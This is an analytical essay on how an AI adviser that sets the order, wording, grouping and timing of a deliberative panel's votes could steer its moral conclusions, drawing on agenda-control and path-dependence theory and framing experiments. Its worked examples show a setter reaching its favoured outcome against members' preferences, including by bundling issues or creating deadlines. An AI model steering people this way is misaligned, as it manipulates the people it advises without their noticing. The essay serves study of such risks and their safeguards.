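# Steering by order and wording: what an AI adviser could do to collective moral conclusions under fixed rules of deliberation

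## What fixed rules settle and what they leave to the adviser

Groups that deliberate on moral questions can agree beforehand on who takes part, what evidence counts, how to vote and when to stop. These rules are meant to keep anyone from manipulating the result. But someone still has to choose the order and wording of the group's questions, and that person may be able to influence the conclusion. AI systems can now make these choices.

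Suppose a parliament picks sixty citizens by lot and asks them what people alive today owe to people not yet born. Researchers call such a panel a mini-public. Before the first meeting, the organisers fix the membership, approve a pack of evidence and a list of options, decide that a simple majority will settle the outcome, and set a deadline for the panel's report. Together these rules form a fixed procedure. An AI adviser, which has no vote, answers members' questions from the evidence pack, drafts the agenda for each session and writes the summary that members read the next morning. It invents nothing, withholds nothing that a member asks for, and breaks no rule.

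The rules settle a good deal. Nobody can pack the panel or send its awkward members home. Nobody can slip in a forged study, or even a sound one that the organisers have not vetted. A minority that loses cannot demand a recount under some other rule, and it cannot keep the meeting going until its opponents give up. But six things remain open, and in this panel they fall to the adviser:

- The order of the questions. Members can ask first whether a person's date of birth matters morally and afterwards what to spend, or they can look at the bill first.
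- The wording of each question. A plan that keeps 90 per cent of a wetland is also a plan that destroys 10 per cent of it.
- The grouping of options. Three measures can go to a single vote as a package or to three separate votes.
- The stress of a summary. If ten members spoke about public debt and ten about extinction, an accurate page can open with either.
- The default. Some draft text stands unless a majority amends it, and someone has to pick the draft.
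- The moment of the vote. The rules name the last permissible day and say nothing about the hour, so the adviser can call a vote straight after a moving testimony or leave it until morning.

More rules could take some of these choices away from the adviser. They could fix the default, for example, or have the organisers draw the order of sessions by lot. It is harder to see how organisers could word in advance a question that members only think of on the fourth day.

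### Adding, ordering and describing

Three different powers are easy to confuse. Adding an option changes what the group can choose. Ordering the options (sequencing) changes how the group moves through the list without changing what is on it. Describing the options (framing) involves choosing among wordings that differ in emphasis but not in content. In the study of voting, an agenda is the set of options together with their order, so an agenda setter may hold the first two powers at once. The distinction matters because a safeguard against one power can be useless against another. For example, a closed list of options prevents additions but leaves the order open to manipulation, and drawing the order by lot does not restrict the wording.

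The panel's organisers seem to have reserved for themselves the power to add options, but an adviser can still limit the outcomes by grouping measures. Three yes-or-no measures allow eight outcomes when voted on separately and only two when voted on as a package, so an adviser that bundles them removes six outcomes without changing the official list.

People also want an adviser to keep at least some of these powers. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note that its author says took a couple of days, includes draft instructions telling an AI adviser to help users see alternatives they have missed and, when the stakes are high, to question how they have framed the decision. In one worked example, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development, and the model answer adds several options, including a 90-day pause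 with criteria for resuming. The draft also tells the adviser not to push users toward any particular view, and suggests judging a reframing by whether the user would be thankful for it, now or in hindsight.

That test seems sensible for one person making one decision. It fits a panel badly, because a new description of the question that pleases forty members may cause the other twenty to lose. The draft also has no rule on the order in which an adviser should take up the options.

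### Steering, rhetoric and heresthetic

Steering means moving a group's conclusion towards a chosen result through sequencing or framing, with no new evidence and no breach of the rules. An adviser that shuffles the sessions at random may well alter the outcome, but it is not steering, because it has no chosen result. Ordinary persuasion, such as showing a member a gap in her argument or telling her of a finding she did not know, gives her a new reason that she can examine and reject, whereas steering does not. The two can overlap, since a summary that opens with a study nobody had noticed probably informs its readers and steers them at the same time. The distinction is clear when members have taken in exactly the same material and only its order or wording differs.

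In the 1980s, the American political scientist William Riker drew a related distinction between two ways of winning. A speaker using rhetoric wins by persuading others to change their preferences. Riker coined the word "heresthetic", from a Greek word for choosing, for winning by arranging the choice so that people's existing preferences produce a different result. In heresthetic, persuasion is secondary or plays no part.

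Riker found examples in the making of the American constitution. A *Comment* on his essay about the ratification campaign describes one he worked out with Evelyn Fink. The federalists, who wanted the constitution adopted, asked for formally unconditional ratification but informally promised later amendments. A delegate who wanted amendments could then vote yes without changing his views.

The order of votes alone can also change the outcome. A member of the British parliament might want Scotland to stay in the United Kingdom and the United Kingdom to leave the European Union. If Scots are more likely to choose independence after the United Kingdom leaves, he can improve his chances of getting both results by having the Scottish referendum held first, without changing any voter's mind.

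Sequencing of this sort is plainly heresthetic. Framing is harder to classify. Policy & Politics' *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) counts it as heresthetic because a new frame for an unpopular policy can tap attitudes that people already hold but had not applied to it. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who write about how to win support for merging local governments, likewise define heresthetic as exploiting an audience's latent attitudes. One might object that a voter whose ranking flips when the wording changes has changed her preference, which is what rhetoric was supposed to do. Riker's own definition allows both readings, since it covers manipulating "the structure of tastes and alternatives", which includes tastes. The label matters little for the panel, because whether the adviser has drawn out an old attitude or produced a new one, it has given no new reason.

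### Three voters and three options

An example with three people is enough to show that order can decide a result. Suppose the panel must name the first duty that people today have to future generations, and must choose from three candidates: guarding against human extinction (survival), preserving the natural world (nature), and leaving behind more capital and knowledge (wealth). Three members rank them as follows.

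| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | survival | nature | wealth |
| Omar | nature | wealth | survival |
| Ines | wealth | survival | nature |

Ruth, Ines and Omar each have a coherent ranking. When the options are compared two at a time, Ruth and Ines prefer survival to nature, Ruth and Omar prefer nature to wealth, and Omar and Ines prefer wealth to survival. The majority's preferences run in a circle, called a majority cycle, so no option can be called what the group wants most.

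Let the adviser arrange two votes, with the winner of the first going on to meet the option held back.

| First vote | Winner | Option held back | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| survival against nature | survival | wealth | wealth |
| nature against wealth | nature | survival | survival |
| wealth against survival | wealth | nature | nature |

The option that enters last wins every time. An adviser that knows the three rankings can therefore get whichever conclusion it wants by choosing the order of the votes, even though the count is fair and no voter changes their mind. The result does not depend on the group being small. If each member is replaced by a bloc of twenty, the sixty citizens divide 40 to 20 in every vote. This is path dependence, meaning that the same questions in a different order lead to a different answer.

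The table assumes that members vote sincerely, for whichever option they prefer in each vote, but sophisticated voters look ahead. In the first row, Ruth can foresee that if survival wins the first vote, it will lose the next to wealth, the option she likes least. She therefore does better to vote for nature at the start, and nature then beats both survival and wealth. If all three members reason this way, the first row ends in nature, the second in wealth and the third in survival. Foresight changes which conclusion each order produces, but some order still produces each of the three.

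Ruth's vote for nature is an example of something the philosopher William MacAskill mentioned in a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. He recalled that under basically any voting system, someone can in some circumstances get a better result by misreporting what they want. The adviser's power is separate from this power of voters and does not require a vote.

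Changing the result by reordering the votes requires a cycle, at least in votes of this kind. Suppose Ines swaps her first two choices, putting survival first. Survival now beats each of the other options in a one-to-one vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. It will win whatever the order, so an adviser that can only rearrange sincere votes cannot change the outcome. How much an agenda setter can do therefore depends on people's preferences. McKelvey's theorem covers options that vary along several dimensions at once, where the agenda setter's prospects look much better.

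### The long reflection

A parliament can ignore a panel's report or convene another panel the following year. The stakes are higher when a conclusion may be final, as in one proposal from moral philosophy. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord imagines that humanity first secures itself against catastrophe and then takes its time to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this period the Long Reflection. In a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he described it as the middle of three phases, between achieving security and carrying out the plan, and said that it could be "as long as it needs to be". He argued against hurrying because people may be unable to revise the choices they make at the end.

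One of the interviewers, Arden Koehler, asked whether such a reflection might just look like politics. Ord granted that this was a real challenge. His standard was a consensus that people in a thousand years could be expected to agree with, rather than a settlement that reflects who held power when the fighting stopped. A conclusion that depended on the order of the votes would surely fail that standard too, even if nobody had fought.

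In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill called it reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new kinds of moral experience, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong or hand it over only gradually. As on the panel, but on a far larger scale, the AI systems would write the briefing and have no vote. MacAskill said that how to set up the reflection was a "super important" question and still open. He suggested one arrangement in which every living person would get an equal share of the universe and could trade it. An agenda setter would then have little to do, because people would not have to reach a joint conclusion. But MacAskill doubted that this was the best process, because if there is a correct moral view, many people might miss it.

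Estimates of how long this reflection would take have fallen. In 2018, MacAskill spoke of perhaps a million years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. If that is right, people would read most of the reasoning in AI-written summaries, and the fourth item on the panel's list of open choices would matter most.

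Some doubt that anything like the long reflection will happen. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, objects that holding off irreversible change for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few particular disasters. MacAskill thought in 2018 that a long reflection was very unlikely, and in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) he treats it as one proposal among several for a society on track to a very good future. Even without a long reflection, any group that leaves judgment to people and preparation to AI will face the problem of the adviser.

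The proposal raises a choice about where to put the safeguards. They can govern how people reflect, as in MacAskill's 2026 list of helpful conditions, which includes structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time. They can also limit what people may conclude. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers requiring a delay or a large supermajority for certain options, such as humanity's deliberate extinction. Governing only the procedure relies on arguments, not presentation, to decide the outcome, but limiting a conclusion requires someone to name it before the reflection that was meant to test it.

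### Four views

The first view is that an adviser can still steer a group under fixed rules. Its defenders cite majority cycles and experiments in which order or wording seems to change people's moral judgments while the evidence stays the same. The second view is that better rules can contain steering, for instance by letting members propose amendments or ensuring that they hear each question framed in opposing ways. Defenders of the third view would fix some conclusions as well as the procedure. The fourth view is that there may be no neutral baseline for measuring how far an adviser has steered, because every presentation has some order and some wording.

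Part of this disagreement is philosophical, but much of it depends on facts. It depends on how often the preferences of real groups form cycles, and whether an adviser could know those preferences well enough to exploit a cycle. It also depends on whether order and wording shift moral judgments enough to change which side has a majority, and whether the shift shrinks when people have expertise, have time to reflect, or argue with others who saw the opposite wording. Finally, it depends on what AI systems have done when they worked inside a fixed procedure, and whether anyone looking at the agenda and the summaries afterwards could tell that the adviser had steered the outcome.

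## The view that whoever orders the votes can choose the outcome

In the example of the three duties, the adviser's power came from a majority cycle among three members. In the 1970s, political scientists proved that once a question has more than one part, such cycles can include almost everything a group might choose. The adviser's power would have little practical importance if cycles were rare or included only a few of the options.

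### When the agenda setter can propose anything

Suppose the panel must set two yearly budgets, one for guarding against human extinction and one for preserving nature. Every proposal is a pair of numbers, like a point on a map. Ruth's favourite is 30 million for survival and 20 million for nature, or (30, 20). Omar's is (20, 30). Ines, who would rather invest the money, wants (20, 20). All three like a proposal less the further it lies from their favourite. The panel starts from (23, 23), a compromise fairly close to all three favourites, and the agenda setter offers three replacements, one after another.

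| Proposal | Distance from Ruth's favourite | Distance from Omar's | Distance from Ines's | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (23, 23) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.2 | starting point |
| (23, 18) | 7.3 | 12.4 | 3.6 | Ruth, Ines |
| (31, 27) | 7.1 | 11.4 | 13.0 | Ruth, Omar |
| (10, 27) | 21.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 | Omar, Ines |

Each replacement is a little closer than the previous proposal to two members' favourites and further from the third's, so it passes by two votes to one. After three votes the panel has adopted (10, 27), which Ruth, Omar and Ines all like less than the compromise they started with.

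McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that this example is not a special case. He assumed that options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, that each member prefers options closer to their own favourite, and that a simple majority decides between the standing proposal and each new one. Then either some point is unbeatable, or a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. With an odd number of members, an unbeatable point requires their favourites to balance precisely around it, so a small shift in one favourite usually makes that point beatable.

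In 1978, Norman Schofield extended the result beyond preferences based on distance. He required only that members' utility functions be differentiable, meaning roughly that their liking for an option changes smoothly as the option changes. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of his proofs. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed even less, requiring only that utility functions be continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. He concluded that virtually all points belong to a single cycle, and that an agenda can lead a group even to an option that everyone likes less than some alternative, as happened to Ruth, Omar and Ines.

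The theorems require more than one dimension, because on a single scale with single-peaked preferences the middle member's favourite beats every alternative. They also assume that members vote sincerely, and that the setter knows where the members' favourites lie and is free to invent proposals. Even then, some outcomes are easier to reach than others. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that plausible agendas tend to end near the centre of the members' opinions.

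### When the list is closed

The panel's organisers have approved a list of options, so its adviser cannot invent a proposal like (31, 27). Suppose the list holds four drafts of a statement on what people owe to future generations, labelled w, x, y and z, with z as the default. The adviser prefers w, then x, then y, then z. Three members rank the drafts as follows, in an example from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023).

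| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Carla | y | z | w | x |

In head-to-head votes, draft w beats x, x beats y, and y beats z, each by two to one. Draft y also beats w, and z beats x. All three members prefer z to w.

When people vote sincerely, the outcomes the adviser can reach by ordering the votes depend on the top cycle, the smallest set of options each of which beats every option outside the set. This result goes back to work by Nicholas Miller in 1977. If there are no ties, one can always arrange the members of a top cycle in a circle so that each beats the next. Here w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w, so the top cycle contains all four drafts.

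To make a chosen option win, the adviser lists the options in cycle order, starting with that one. Voting starts with the last two options on the list, and the winner of each vote faces the next option up. For w to win, the list is w, x, y, z, so y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x. For x to win, the list is x, y, z, w, so the adviser puts z against w first, then adds y, and then x. Any options outside the top cycle go at the end of the list, where they lose as soon as a member of the top cycle enters.

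If every option must face a vote, an option outside the top cycle can never win, because every option in the top cycle beats it. If voters are sincere, an adviser who sets the order can therefore make any option in the top cycle win, but no other. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the top cycle.

It is harder to say how large the top cycle will be in practice. When options are spread through a space of several dimensions and no point is unbeatable, Feld and Grofman, in *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, expect the cycle to include most or all of them. That may not hold for a short list of moral statements. If members disagree mainly about one thing, such as how much to sacrifice for the future, one draft may well beat all the rest.

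### Voters who look ahead

Anna, Ben and Carla all prefer z to w, and they could have kept z if they had foreseen the result of the votes. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast worked out how much such foresight limits an agenda setter who announces the whole order in advance. They studied the amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote becomes the default for the next, and found that the setter can obtain only options that the starting default does not "cover". One option covers another if it beats the other and everything that beats it also beats the other.

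In the example, z covers w because z beats w directly and y, the only draft that beats z, also beats w. So no announced order of amendments can produce w. If the adviser announces y, then x, then w, which would have worked on sincere voters, members see that accepting x in the second vote would lead to w in the third. Two of the three prefer y to w, so they stop at y.

The adviser can still do better than y. It announces that the panel will vote on x first and y second. If x passes, it will survive the second vote, because x beats y. If x fails, y will defeat z. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between x and y, though it looks like one between x and z, so Anna and Ben vote for x, even though z is Anna's favourite. Because the panel members look ahead, the adviser gets x, which is one place below w in its ranking.

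That protection depends on the voting procedure. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) criticises earlier research for assuming that every agenda follows the amendment procedure, when congressional and committee agendas often do not. If the setter can choose any agenda that common parliamentary practice allows, the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters.

Suppose instead that accepting any draft ends the debate, and the adviser announces the order w, x, y. If the panel gets as far as y, y will beat the default, z. Rejecting x would therefore lead to y, and a majority prefers x to y, so the panel would accept x. Rejecting w would then lead to x, and a majority prefers w to x, so the panel accepts w in the first vote. The adviser gets its favourite, w, even though the order is public and everyone has looked ahead. Ali and colleagues note that under this procedure,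 someone who announces the agenda can obtain any outcome that a chain of majority preferences connects to the default.

### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

Ali and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the setter announces the order. In their model, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. It has more flexibility but cannot make credible promises, because voters know that it will always do whatever suits it at the time. The adviser in the opening example works this way, drafting the agenda session by session.

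Suppose there are three votes under the amendment procedure, starting from z. We can solve the problem by working backward from the last vote, in which the adviser offers the draft it likes best among those that can beat the default. It offers w against x and x against y, but against z it can only offer y. Knowing this, everyone can work out what will happen with two votes left, and then with three.

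| Default draft | Result with one vote left | With two votes left | With three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

In the first vote, the adviser proposes y against z. The table shows that the process will end in w if y passes and in x if y fails. Anna and Carla prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though y is Anna's least favourite draft and z is her favourite.

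In the second vote, the adviser proposes x against y. If x passes, the final result will be w. If x fails, y will face x again in the last vote, and x will win. Anna and Carla vote for x because they still prefer w to x. Ben votes against x, his own favourite, so that it will win the last vote. In the third vote, w beats x, again with the votes of Anna and Carla.

All three members have reasoned correctly and ended with w, a draft that each of them ranks below z, the one they started with. They could not count on keeping z, because if it had survived to the last vote, the adviser would have offered y, and Ben and Carla would have accepted it. A pact to reject every proposal would leave all three better off than w does, but Ben and Carla would have a reason to break it at that last vote. Ali and colleagues leave open how far binding voting blocs would weaken a setter.

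The adviser can even propose w in the first vote, without approaching it gradually. Acceptance then means w and rejection means x, so Anna and Carla will pass it.

In the model, the setter may bring back a defeated draft or leave one out. A stricter rule could require every draft to face exactly one vote, but in this example it would not stop an adviser who can order the last two votes after seeing the first. The adviser opens with w against z. If w wins, the adviser puts y next and x last. Members then see that replacing w with y would end in x, so Anna and Carla keep w. If w loses, the adviser puts x next and y last, which ends in x. Anna and Carla therefore support w in the opening vote.

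Announcing the order would remove that freedom here, but in other cases it can help the setter. Ali and colleagues give another pattern of majorities, in which x beats both w and z. A setter who chooses as it goes can get only x. But if it can bind itself to propose w and then y, leaving x out, voters accept w because rejecting it would give them y. Without that commitment the threat of y would not be credible, and voters would reject w because they know the setter would then rather propose x than y. A rule that forces every option on the list to a vote would block this threat.

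### When the setter gets everything

Ali and colleagues trace the setter's power to a condition they call manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. The four drafts meet this condition because the adviser and a majority prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. With a finite list of options and strict preferences, the setter can guarantee its favourite from any starting default if and only if the problem is manipulable and enough votes are held. Holding one fewer vote than there are options is always enough.

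Their geometric result is more worrying. If options are points in a space of three or more dimensions and members prefer options closer to their own favourites, almost every arrangement of favourites is manipulable. For any proposal other than the setter's favourite, some small changes leave the setter almost indifferent, and in three dimensions the directions of these changes form a plane. Unless the favourites line up in an unusual way, a majority will prefer at least one of these changes to the current proposal. The setter can then tilt that change slightly towards its own favourite, so that it gains too and keeps the majority. By repeating this step, the setter can move the group as close to its own favourite as it likes.

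This works even if the members nearly agree with one another and the setter's favourite lies far from all of theirs. But in two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the area that the members' favourites enclose. An adviser could get round this by adding an issue. If the panel is deciding on two budgets, the adviser can make the question manipulable by tying them to a third matter, even one already settled to its liking. The panel's rules leave the grouping of options open, so grouping is a source of power over members who look ahead.

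Side payments have a similar effect. When a proposal can move money or other benefits between people, the setter can take a little from one voter and give some to everybody else. Three rounds of voting are then enough for the setter to get its favourite outcome under simple majority rule, though stricter majorities can require more. This applies to a panel that decides who pays for protecting future generations, but not to one that ranks moral principles, which has no such benefits to hand out.

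The result is weaker for a short list of statements. Some sets of preferences over a finite list are manipulable and some are not, and neither kind is negligible. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's rankings and that voters work through every branch of the process without error. Ali and colleagues leave open whether the setter keeps its power over people who look only a step or two ahead, though they suspect the answer depends on what kind of partial foresight people have. Since the setter wins against voters with no foresight and against voters with perfect foresight, one might expect it to win in between, but that does not prove it would.

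### What a deadline does

The number of votes also matters. Starting from z, the adviser gets y with one vote, x with two, and w with three. But an endless process is the worst case for the adviser.

Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong, and later Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, modelled processes with no last round. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process stops only when the setter proposes the text that already stands or voters reject a proposal, so any draft the group adopts can be revised again. Ali and colleagues apply this version to the four drafts. If x becomes the default, w will replace it. Once the group has reached y, members therefore know that accepting x means accepting w. A majority prefers y to w, so they reject x. Starting from z, the adviser can get the group no further than y.

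A last round changes this because it lets the adviser make a final offer. If one vote is left and y is the default, x passes because there is no time to replace it with w. Members who reject an earlier proposal have to expect that offer. In the open-ended process, the adviser cannot promise to stop at x.

Ali and colleagues prove for finite lists in general that more votes before a known end never hurt the setter, and that an open-ended process never leaves the setter better off than a single vote would. They add that a setter without a natural deadline has a reason to create one, by stirring up a sense of crisis or tying the issue to another matter with a fixed date.

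The panel's deadline was meant to stop a minority from holding out. If the adviser can hold several votes before the deadline and choose each one as it goes, the deadline also gives it the final offer it needs. The organisers could reduce this power by allowing only one vote. They could also let the panel reopen whatever it adopts, but the deadline would then lose much of its purpose.

The Long Reflection looks safer on this count because it has no set end, but it would be protected only while nobody knew when it would end. The results for finite processes also hold if the deadline becomes known partway through, and three rounds' notice is enough when benefits can move between people. A reflection that leads to an irreversible choice must eventually have a last round, and whoever can declare that it is near may gain a good deal.

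### The flying club

The theorems describe ideal voters, but in the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott had the chance to try agenda setting on real ones. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to replace its aircraft, and both had preferences about the new fleet. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred (Plott and Levine 1978, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*). Members had strong, conflicting opinions about the remaining options, and the club was to choose by majority vote at a single meeting.

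A group can't vote on a few hundred fleets two at a time in one evening. Groups usually narrow the options instead and then choose among the rest by a predetermined procedure, which is the practice Levine and Plott (1977) examined in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*. Each of the club's votes was a choice between sets of fleets. A vote on fleet size, for instance, set every fleet of one size against every fleet of another.

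When a panel votes between sets of options, an agenda setter has power even without a majority cycle. Suppose five panel members are choosing between no budget for future generations, a small one and a large one. Two want none and two want a large budget, but all four have the small one as their second choice. The fifth prefers a small budget, then none, then a large one. The small budget is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others three to two.

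Now suppose members vote for whichever set of options contains their favourite. If the adviser first asks whether to spend anything at all, three say yes, and the small budget then beats the large one. If it first asks whether to take a clear stand, either for a large budget or for none, four say yes, which eliminates the small budget, and the panel then votes to spend nothing. The small budget would have won a series of one-to-one votes in any order, but here the adviser can get it eliminated before members compare it with either alternative alone.

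Some members might instead vote against the set containing the option they fear most. Plott and Levine allowed for this by assuming that each person follows one of several decision rules with some probability, so an agenda setter could predict the group's decision without knowing how any particular member would vote. They then tested the theory on committees in the laboratory and concluded from the results that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

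This is good evidence that an agenda can control a group's decision in some circumstances. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, and Plott and Levine admitted that they did not yet know the limits of the effect or the exact principles behind it. The club was also a single case, and the two members who managed and described it had a stake in the outcome.

The experimenters had severely restricted conversation in the laboratory committees. People who can talk may discover how the agenda is affecting their choices, and several theories predicted that its influence would fall as they talked more. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore designed an experiment to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose. This experiment is closer to the panel's situation, since the panel's members will talk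 for days before they vote, but neither the flying club nor these committees had to decide a moral question.

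## The view that order and wording change conclusions when opinions and evidence stay the same

McKelvey's theorem and the later work on agenda setters deal with groups that choose among rival policies. Moral deliberation mostly involves answering linked questions. A panel on future generations, for example, will face the questions of whether a person's date of birth matters, what follows if it does not, and how much people today must give up. The panel's answers to some of these questions may logically determine the rest, so an adviser can affect the conclusion by deciding which questions come first, without changing the list of policies.

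### Three linked questions

Suppose three panel members consider two propositions and a conditional that joins them:

- P: Future people count equally with people alive today.
- The conditional: If P, then R.
- R: People today must make large sacrifices.

| Member | P | If P, then R | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Emil | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Faye | rejects | accepts | rejects |
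| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each of the three members is consistent. Emil thinks future people count equally but the present can do right by them without large sacrifices. Faye thinks equal concern would demand large sacrifices, but that people do not owe the future equal concern. Yet majorities accept P, accept that P implies R, and reject R, and these three verdicts cannot all be right. Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in the 1980s in courts with several judges, where a majority could support each condition for a ruling while a majority opposed the ruling itself.

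*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, published in a journal in 2004) describes what happens when a group decides such questions one at a time. The model starts from initial dispositions, the verdicts that a person or group would give on each proposition if it came up alone. A majority vote can supply a group's dispositions. A decision path is the order in which the propositions come up. At each step, the group checks whether its earlier decisions already imply an answer. If they do, the group accepts that answer even if the majority disagrees. Otherwise, it follows its disposition.

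The panel can now reach three different sets of conclusions.

| Order | First decision | Second decision | Third decision, forced by logic | Whose view wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, conditional, R | accept P | accept the conditional | accept R | Dora's |
| P, R, conditional | accept P | reject R | reject the conditional | Emil's |
| R, conditional, P | reject R | accept the conditional | reject P | Faye's |

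The other three orders lead to the same three results, because the result depends only on which question comes last. The panel's earlier answers commit it to answering that question against the view of two of its three members. The adviser can therefore decide which majority to overrule by choosing the last question.

Each path also looks like respectable moral reasoning, and someone who read the minutes of any one of these meetings would find no bad inference. Some philosophers accept a principle and follow it to a demanding conclusion. Others find the conclusion unacceptable and give up the principle, or deny that the principle leads to it.

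All this depends on the rule that earlier decisions bind later ones. List thinks the rule fits best where courts follow precedent, where a government would lose credibility by going back on its word, where reversing a decision would be too burdensome, or where some questions really are prior to others. A panel with a deadline also has some reason to adopt it, because it cannot reopen every vote. If the panel instead let newer decisions override older ones, it would accept P and the conditional, then reject R and have to give up either P or the conditional. Logic does not determine which, so the power would pass from whoever set the order to whoever drafts the correction.

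### When order matters

List's first result is that order matters for a group when the propositions it would accept if each came up alone cannot all be true together. The group will then accept some proposition on one path and deny it on another. If the propositions can all be true together, no two paths will contradict each other.

The proof also shows how an adviser could steer a group. A group can reach a conclusion by some path exactly when a consistent set of propositions that it is disposed to accept implies that conclusion. The adviser does not have to search through the possible orders, which number more than three million for ten propositions. It needs premises that imply its preferred conclusion, are consistent with one another, and would each win a majority. It then presents the premises in any order, followed by the conclusion.

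A milder kind of path dependence can affect a group whose dispositions are consistent. A group might be ready to accept P and the conditional but have no verdict on R. It leaves R open if R comes up first but has to accept R if it comes up last. Such a group violates deductive closure, the requirement to accept everything in question that follows from what one already accepts.

A single person can avoid both kinds of path dependence by holding consistent views and accepting what follows from them. Dora, Emil and Faye all do this, but their panel is still path-dependent. List's second result concerns voting rules that decide each proposition only by the votes on it and apply the same standard to every proposition. No such rule can guarantee that a group avoids path dependence if members may hold any complete and consistent combination of views, every member has equal weight, and the process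 gives a verdict on every proposition. Under these conditions, any such rule makes order matter for some combinations of views, but not necessarily for every group.

Giving up any of the three conditions has a drawback. If one member's views always prevail, order no longer affects the conclusions, but the other members have no influence. If the panel accepts only what every member accepts, order also has no effect, but a single member can leave a question undecided.

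A supermajority rule prevents contradictory outcomes, but it can leave questions undecided and still let order change the conclusion. For three propositions and their negations, List's theorem requires more than two thirds, or 41 of the sixty citizens. If Dora, Emil and Faye each stand for a bloc of twenty, every vote divides 40 to 20 and the panel decides nothing. Now suppose 41 citizens accept P and 41 accept the conditional. As few as 22 might accept both, and perhaps nobody else accepts R. The panel would then adopt R with 22 supporters if the adviser took P and the conditional first, but would leave R undecided if the adviser began with R.

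Order also stops mattering under majority voting if the group meets List's condition, which is that its members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are to one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, so the group's views are as consistent as hers. Dora, Emil and Faye cannot form such a row, because each of them is alone on one proposition and would have to stand at one of its two ends. List left to later research how often real groups meet this condition and how anyone could bring that about.

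His third result concerns manipulation. Whoever sets the order can exploit path dependence, and one of List's examples shows that this can lead a group to a conclusion every member rejects. Three ministers all oppose a tax rise. They agree that increasing spending on education, health care and defence together would require one. Each minister supports a different two of the three increases, so each increase has a majority. If the ministers vote on spending first, all three increases pass, and the government has to adopt a tax rise that no minister wanted. If they vote on tax first, taxes stay where they are and whichever spending increase comes last fails.

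The members can manipulate the process too. Suppose the panel considers P, the conditional and R in that order, and Faye cares most about avoiding large sacrifices. If she votes honestly, R passes. If she votes against the conditional despite believing it, the conditional fails by two votes to one and R fails too. List proved that under majority voting no individual has a reason to misreport her views when order makes no difference. When order could make a difference, agreeing on it in advance takes away the adviser's power, but some members may still have a reason to misstate their moral beliefs.

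### How wording can change the order of thoughts

Many people's moral views are less orderly than Faye's. In another of List's examples, a man is inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime, and that if it does, it is justifiable. He can reason validly to either conclusion, rejecting national service if he starts with freedom and endorsing it if he starts with crime.

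Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, used this idea to explain why a change of wording can change a decision. They distinguish the target proposition, which the person has to decide, from the background propositions she considers on the way. In their account, a frame changes her conclusion if and only if two conditions hold. First, her dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the target, meaning that some propositions she is inclined to accept imply it and others imply its negation. She may never notice the conflict, because she need not be inclined to accept any proposition together with its own negation. Second, the two wordings actually lead her to consider the background propositions in orders that lead to different answers.

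They apply this to the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States expected a disease to kill 600 people. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Programs A and C are the same, and so are B and D. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A, the sure option, while 78 per cent of the second chose D, the gamble.

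Each group saw only one version, so no participant gave contradictory answers. But 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure option, and only 22 per cent of the second group did. If the groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen the sure option under the first group's wording and the gamble under the second group's.

Gold and List suggest that the two wordings start people on different paths.

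| Step | When the options describe people saved | When the options describe people dying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sure program will certainly save some people. | The sure program will certainly leave some people to die. |
| 2 | The gamble may save nobody. | The gamble may spare everybody. |
| 3 | It is not worth risking that nobody survives when one could save some for certain. | It is unacceptable to leave some people to certain death when everybody might live. |
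| 4 | Prefer the sure program. | Prefer the gamble. |

Someone might well agree with each principle in the third row when considering it alone, but the two conflict in this case. She does not notice the conflict because she stops thinking once she reaches a decision, and by then she has considered only one of them.

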